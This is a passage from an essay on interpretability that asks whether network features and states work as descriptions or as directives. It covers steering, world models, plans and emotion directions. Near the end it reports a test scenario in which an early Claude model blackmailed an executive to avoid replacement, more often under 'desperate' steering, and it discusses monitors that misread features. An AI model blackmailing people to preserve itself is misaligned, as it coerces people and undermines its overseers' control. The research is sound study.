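The distinction between input and output features may not match the one between descriptions and commands, because an output feature may be only a trigger in Ward's sense, a state that reliably causes one behaviour without representing anything. If amplifying the "hair" feature only raises the scores of a few tokens, the feature works in one way, as a motoneuron does. To be a command by Ward's criterion, it would have to be able to produce the same outcome through different behaviours. Researchers could test this by blocking every token for "hair" and checking whether the model wrote about braids or a ponytail instead. The output score is not enough to test this because it covers only a single next token from a fixed list.

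The fluent sentence about the girl's hair is only weak evidence that the feature is a command. The model would probably also have continued sensibly if a person had typed the word "hair", because it adapts each new token to the text so far.

An output feature may also describe what comes next. When a model reads someone else's text, its probabilities are predictions. If it gives a high probability to "hair" and the next word is "dress", the prediction was wrong. When the model writes, a program picks the next token using the same probabilities, so the same state helps determine the text. As with Anscombe's shopping list, the difference lies in how the state is used, in this case by a program outside the network.

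The "primary" feature is a better candidate for a description, and the best evidence for this is what it causes. When Arad and colleagues steered with it very strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as though the previous word had been "primary". The feature's output score was almost zero because it did not make the model write "primary". But the later layers responded as they would to a text that contained the word, as one would expect if they use the feature as a record of the text and steering had made that record false. In general, features with high input scores led the model to write words that often occur next to the words on their lists.

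Effects like these pass through many later features before they reach the output. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (November 2026) trace these effects by training the features at each layer to predict those at the next. They treat a match between features in neighbouring layers as weaker evidence than the results of interventions.

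A feature's effects can also depend on context. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) notes that steering with one feature can push outputs in inconsistent directions and disturb unrelated behaviour. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and measured how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Few features had one consistent effect. They distinguish "value-like" features, which relate to stored facts such as a city's country, from "pointer-like" features, which are active during operations such as copying. In one copying task, the model sees a random string of words followed by "enlarged", and must write "enlarged" when the string reappears. The effects of value-like features often varied along a few directions, while those of pointer-like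 features were mostly scattered, as expected if the right answer depends on what the model has to copy.

A pointer-like feature would do badly on a test that uses one neutral prompt and a fixed list of tokens, but it may be closer to a command than the "hair" feature is. If a feature makes the model repeat whatever followed the string last time, it produces one outcome, a correct copy, through different words, much as a monkey's premotor state produces a grasp with different fingers. To establish that a feature does this, one would have to show that removing it specifically lowers the score of the correct copy in each context, and that activating it makes the model copy when it otherwise would not. Scattered effects are not enough, because Hoang and colleagues chose these features for being regularly active when the model answered correctly, and a feature that supported many kinds of processing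 could also have scattered effects.

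## World models, plans and the attribution of beliefs and goals to trained networks

A language model's output can be interpreted as describing text or as directing it, because its next-token probabilities are predictions when the model reads but help produce the text when it writes. How to judge these probabilities depends partly on how the model was trained. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe two phases of training. In pretraining, the model reads the start of a passage, such as a Wikipedia article, and predicts what follows. Training then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. In fine-tuning, which comes later, people typically rate several answers the model has written to the same prompt, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

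Suppose 30 per cent of the web pages that discuss a certain question give the right answer, and the rest repeat a popular myth. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Pretraining minimises

−0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = 0.3. If later training gives one point for the right answer and none for the myth, the average reward is q, which is highest when q = 1. A model with q = 1 would forecast web pages badly, but when it answers a user there is no page to forecast.

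Pretraining corrects inaccurate probabilities, while fine-tuning corrects answers that aren't good enough. So fine-tuning makes the model's output more like a directive. It doesn't follow that the model's internal states become directives too, since even a writer who wants to please readers needs accurate information.

One comparison suggests that many internal states survive later training. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions in the activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. They measured activity along these directions just before the model's reply, in versions of the model from before and after later training. The two sets of measurements correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally challenging ones. Later training made "brooding" and "reflective"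 more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active, with the largest changes in the later layers. The training seems mostly to have changed when existing states are active. But the researchers assumed that each direction kept its meaning, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the meanings changed.

Some critics argue that a system trained to predict text cannot have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that these critics confuse a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, not for believing truths, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce.

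### The Othello network and the coherence of world models

The best-known early evidence that a text predictor can describe something beyond its text comes from a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The philosopher David Chalmers explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that they then used probes to read the state of the board from the network's activity. When they changed the activity corresponding to a black piece on square e4 to match a white one, the network produced moves that suited a white piece there.

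These edits are better evidence than the probes alone that the network has a description of the board. The moves that a white piece on e4 allows depend on the rest of the board, so a false record of the board would have effects that vary with the other pieces, whereas a command to play a particular move would not.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks that predict well also have coherent world models. Their tests draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that two histories count as leading to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations.

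A made-up example shows what such a test can detect. A robot walks along a row of 100 rooms, starting in room 50, and a network learns to predict its moves, "left" or "right". A network that always treated both moves as possible would be wrong only at the ends of the row, so it would do very well on a test of single moves without any information about the robot's position. But twenty moves left are possible from room 50 and impossible from room 10. If the network accepts those twenty moves both after a history ending in room 50 and after one ending in room 10, it has failed to distinguish two different states. Similarly, if two histories both end in room 10, the network should accept the same continuations after each.

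Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to games, logic puzzles and navigation. The networks did well on existing tests, but their world models were much less coherent than those tests had suggested. The networks could also fail at tasks only subtly different from those they had learned. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) checks networks with adversarial sequences. It notes that probes may wrongly suggest a sound world model, and that earlier work found the Othello network's model to be fragmented.

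These failures show that predicting the next step well is poor evidence for a single, consistent map. The networks may still contain descriptions, just as someone could have accurate sketches of several neighbourhoods that contradict one another where the neighbourhoods meet.

Researchers also need to agree on what would count as a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that concerns a network's internal states and not its accuracy. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, and they think it would be unhelpful to say that it had a model of the game. Let w be the state of the world that gave rise to the input, z the network's internal state, and φ(w) a simplified description of the world, such as the layout of a board. The network contains a world model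 if some function g satisfies

g(z) = φ(w),

at least approximately. Both functions must be simple, because a complicated enough g could do the modelling itself. Li and colleagues add further conditions:

- **Learned.** No equally simple function can recover φ(w) from the input. Statistics about which words occur together already contain rough information about geography, so finding a map of cities inside a language model may reveal little about what the network has worked out.
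- **Emergent.** No equally simple function can recover φ(w) from the output. If the task is to classify a review as positive or negative, it is no surprise that the network's states carry that information.
- **Causal.** Some aspect of the output depends on g(z).

A world model can also be "local", meaning that the network uses it only for some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that researchers will find no world models more general than these in general-purpose systems.

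Li and colleagues' definition of a world model leaves out the effects of actions, but Pezzulo and colleagues require a world model to predict how the world changes when the agent acts. A record of the current Othello board would meet Li and colleagues' definition but would be only part of a world model for Pezzulo and colleagues.

The definition also doesn't separate descriptions from directives. Li and colleagues' example is a neuron that Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's activity matched the sentiment of the review. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Li and colleagues treat the neuron as a causal model of the reviewer's emotion, but a directive to write positive text could have the same correlation and effect.

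### Plans in a puzzle-solving agent

The theorem about general agents does not establish whether an agent plans using what it has learned about the world. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player has to push four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to finish, so it helps to think ahead. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the effects of its actions.

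The agent has three layers. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid and updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Both sets could also predict "never". Probes that read the numbers for a single square did far better than probes that read the corresponding part of the board directly.

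The predictions for all the squares formed connected routes, usually from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to extend several of these routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, it began with a short route that was impossible and replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box would go to. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves before acting, the routes better predicted what it later did.

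To test whether the routes influenced the agent, the researchers built levels with a short solution and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activity for squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the activity for the first square of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested the intervention on 200 levels of each type, and repeated the test with random directions for comparison.

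| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Same, random directions | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random directions varied widely, but the difference was large, especially in the third layer. The interventions also changed the rest of the route that the probes decoded, which suggests that the agent formed a different plan.

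This is good evidence that the agent contains something that works like a plan. It is harder to say whether this plan-like representation is a directive. The probes were trained to predict the agent's behaviour, so the representation they detect could be the agent's forecast of its own moves. Even if it is a forecast, the interventions show that it also helps to cause the moves, much like the intention to go to Leeds in Millikan's example. But adding "never" to the short route might have worked by giving the agent a false description of that route as unavailable.

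One could test this by moving the agent one square off its planned route. If the plan stayed the same and the agent returned to the route, the agent would be treating the mismatch as a reason to act. If the plan changed to fit the new position, it would look more like a forecast, although a good planner also changes plans when a better route appears. Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" part of their intervention at every step, so their results do not show how long an inserted plan would last by itself.

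Ward's criterion, that a directive representation can produce one outcome through different behaviours, also fits some of these states better than others. The state for a single square specifies one move, so it could be only a trigger. A state that kept a box's target the same while the route changed would be a better candidate for a directive representation. The agent's switch to a longer route weakly suggests such a state, but the probes tested for moves and pushes, not for targets.

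### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model can also settle on a word well before writing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one of Anthropic's examples, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model's second line ends with "rabbit". The researchers found that features for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

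When they then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended with "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended with "green" but did not rhyme. The same kind of intervention at other positions in the text did not change the ending.

The planned word is a good candidate for a command by Ward's criterion. Its contribution is specific, because a different planned word leads to a different ending. Many sentences can also end with "rabbit", so the model could reach the same outcome in different ways. An experimenter could test this by starting the second line with different fixed words and checking whether the model still ended it with "rabbit". The "hair" feature in Google's Gemma model has not passed a test like this.

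However, the same state could be a forecast. During pretraining, guessing the last word of a couplet that someone else had written would help a model predict the words leading up to it. If the model guessed "rabbit" and the poet's line ended with "habit", the guess would be wrong. So a state that describes the end of the line when the model reads may direct the model towards that ending when it writes.

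It is less clear whether other models plan rhymes in this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, and did so better in larger models. They then transferred activity between runs of a model to test whether it relied on this information, and only Gemma-3-27B did. In the other models, the information was present and easy to extract but apparently not used at that point. Baker and colleagues distinguish this from actual use.

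*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models, and that the circuits behind this resemble those in Haiku. The two results need not conflict, since steering may act on a state the model does not ordinarily rely on.

### What it takes to attribute a belief or a goal

Chalmers argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing more than which concepts are active in it. The concepts "kill" and "humans" might be active whether the system represents killing humans or not killing them. We also need to know how the system relates to the proposition it represents. It might believe that there has been an earthquake, want there to be one, think that one is fairly likely, or suppose that there was one to work out what would follow. Philosophers call these relations propositional attitudes.

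Supposition is an important case because it is neither a belief nor a goal. A model continuing a story about a fire in London needs a state with the content that London is on fire, and that state guides what it writes. But the model doesn't make an error if London is not on fire, and the state doesn't give it the goal of starting a fire. So a researcher who found this state would have to work out more than whether it was descriptive before calling it a belief.

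Chalmers proposes "thought logging", which would automatically record a system's attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might include the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He thinks current methods fall well short of this:

- Probes need examples for which researchers know the right answer. Researchers can check whether a statement about Othello is true, but they have no comparable record of what a network wants.
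- Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts. One feature in an earlier Claude model was active when the model flattered people. It might correspond to the concept of flattery, a tendency to flatter or a goal of flattering, and Chalmers says that the published results don't make clear which.
- A model's written reasoning already comes in sentences and may mention goals, but it can misreport or leave out the process that led to the answer.

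For beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** requires the state to distinguish true claims from false ones on subjects we expect the model to know about, but this is not enough by itself. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

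Coherence requires related claims to fit together. If a probe indicates that a model believes the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also indicate that the model believes the dog is to the left of the cup. But an internal state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be fairly coherent without tracking what the model takes to be true.

**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading the state to work across topics. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a network's activity separating true statements from false ones sometimes differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

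**Use** requires the model to rely on the state as one would rely on a belief. Suppose a user is going out in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model recommends the newspaper, this is some evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

The umbrella result could also come from a state that simply discouraged the word "umbrella". Repeating the test with someone who wants to get wet would help distinguish these explanations. If the edit gave the model a false belief, the model should become more willing to suggest an umbrella to this person. If it weakened a tendency to recommend umbrellas, the model should recommend them less to both people. In general, the effect of changing either a belief or a goal should depend on the other.

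Herrmann and Levinstein's standards do not carry over directly to goals, because a goal need not be accurate and people often have conflicting goals. Chalmers mentions a principle that could replace accuracy. Under this principle, a system wants an outcome, roughly, if its actions would bring about that outcome in a world where its beliefs were true. Ward's criterion adds that the system should be able to bring about the outcome in different ways. Researchers need some knowledge of a system's beliefs to apply these tests, and some knowledge of its goals to test whether it uses its beliefs. True beliefs help an honest model inform people and a dishonest one deceive them, so researchers have to investigate beliefs and goals together.

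One objection to the standards is that they partly depend on what is convenient for researchers. A model might keep track of the truth in a different way for each subject, and it would seem odd to deny that it had beliefs just because they were hard to find. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but they say it would not have a single belief-like representation. They also admit that someone could deceive a model by training it on false information, and that the model might then reasonably believe many falsehoods. They still prefer accuracy to reasonableness as a standard because accuracy is easier to test. Choosing standards this way is sensible for finding beliefs, but it makes them less suitable as a definition of belief.

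Some object more broadly that AI systems have no minds, and so cannot believe or want anything. Chalmers replies that researchers can use less demanding notions. His example is a thermostat, which has no mind but clearly, in some sense, represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. This reply avoids a dispute about consciousness, but it doesn't meet Ramsey's challenge to explain what makes the thermostat's states representations. The explanation has to come from how the system uses those states.

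### A feature that is active when a user seems upset

Suppose that researchers find a feature in a chatbot that is active when a user seems upset. When they amplify the feature, the chatbot's replies become gentler. The feature might be:

- a report that the user is upset, which other parts of the network can use for many purposes;
- an instruction to reply gently; or
- both at once, like the hen's food call, so that it registers the user's mood but the network uses it only to make the reply gentler.

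All of these readings fit the evidence so far. To separate them, researchers would have to break the usual connection between an upset user and a gentle reply. They could tell the chatbot to be blunt with everyone, and they could have a calm user ask for a soothing bedtime story. They could also give the chatbot a rule that it must transfer upset users to a human member of staff, and then amplify the feature while a calm user is writing. The readings predict different results:

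| Test | Report | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upset user, chatbot told to be blunt | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Calm user asks for a soothing story | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Feature amplified for a calm user, with the transfer rule | Transfers the user | Replies gently, no transfer | Replies gently, no transfer |

Researchers should also suppress the feature when a user really is upset. If the chatbot then fails to transfer the user, it normally relies on the feature to detect that the user is upset, which amplification alone cannot show. If amplifying the feature led to a transfer but also made the chatbot gentle when it was supposed to be blunt, some parts of the network would be using the feature as a report that the user is upset and others as an instruction to be gentle.

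Sofroniew and colleagues ran a version of part of this experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find a direction for each emotion, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it, averaged the model's activity over those stories, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They then wrote eight messages in which the user's apparent emotion differed from the one a good reply would express. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency.

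The researchers measured activity at the end of the user's message and again just before the reply. Across the emotions and messages, the two measurements had a correlation of only 0.11. "Loving" was more active just before the reply in every case. Activity just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the reply's emotional tone, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. So the same direction seems to reflect the emotion in the user's words at the end of the message and the tone of the coming reply just before it begins. However, the sample was only eight messages, and these correlations do not show that the activity produces the tone.

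Even during the user's message, the directions do not always match the user's feelings. In another test, a user said they felt great after taking a painkiller and asked for more. When the researchers raised the dose from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" direction became more active, although the user was cheerful. The direction seemed to reflect how dangerous the situation was.

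The researchers also found a separate set of directions for the emotions of whichever speaker was not talking. These were nearly at right angles to the directions for the current speaker's emotions, and neither set was specific to the user or the AI. So while the model replies, the direction that indicates an upset user is different from the one that indicates an upset tone in the reply.

Other experiments showed that these states can affect serious decisions. In one test scenario, an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. The "desperate" direction might have given the model an exaggerated description of its situation, which made blackmail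 seem necessary, or it might have pushed the model directly towards drastic action. Some of the steered model's reasoning described blackmail as its only chance of survival, which fits the first explanation. A better test would be to steer the model the same way but ask it only to judge how serious someone else's situation was.

A monitoring system based on the wrong reading of a feature will make predictable mistakes. Suppose the chatbot's feature is an instruction to reply gently, but a monitor treats it as a report that the user is upset. Out of 1,000 conversations, 100 involve upset users, but in 40 of these the chatbot has been told to be blunt. Another 150 involve calm users who want a gentle reply. The monitor flags the 60 + 150 = 210 conversations in which the feature is active. Only 60 of these, about 29 per cent, involve upset users, and the monitor misses the 40 upset users who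 received blunt replies.

The opposite mistake could do more harm. If the feature is a report but developers take it for an instruction to soothe people, they might suppress it to stop the chatbot from flattering users. The chatbot would then lose information it needs for other purposes, and might no longer transfer people in distress to someone who could help them.
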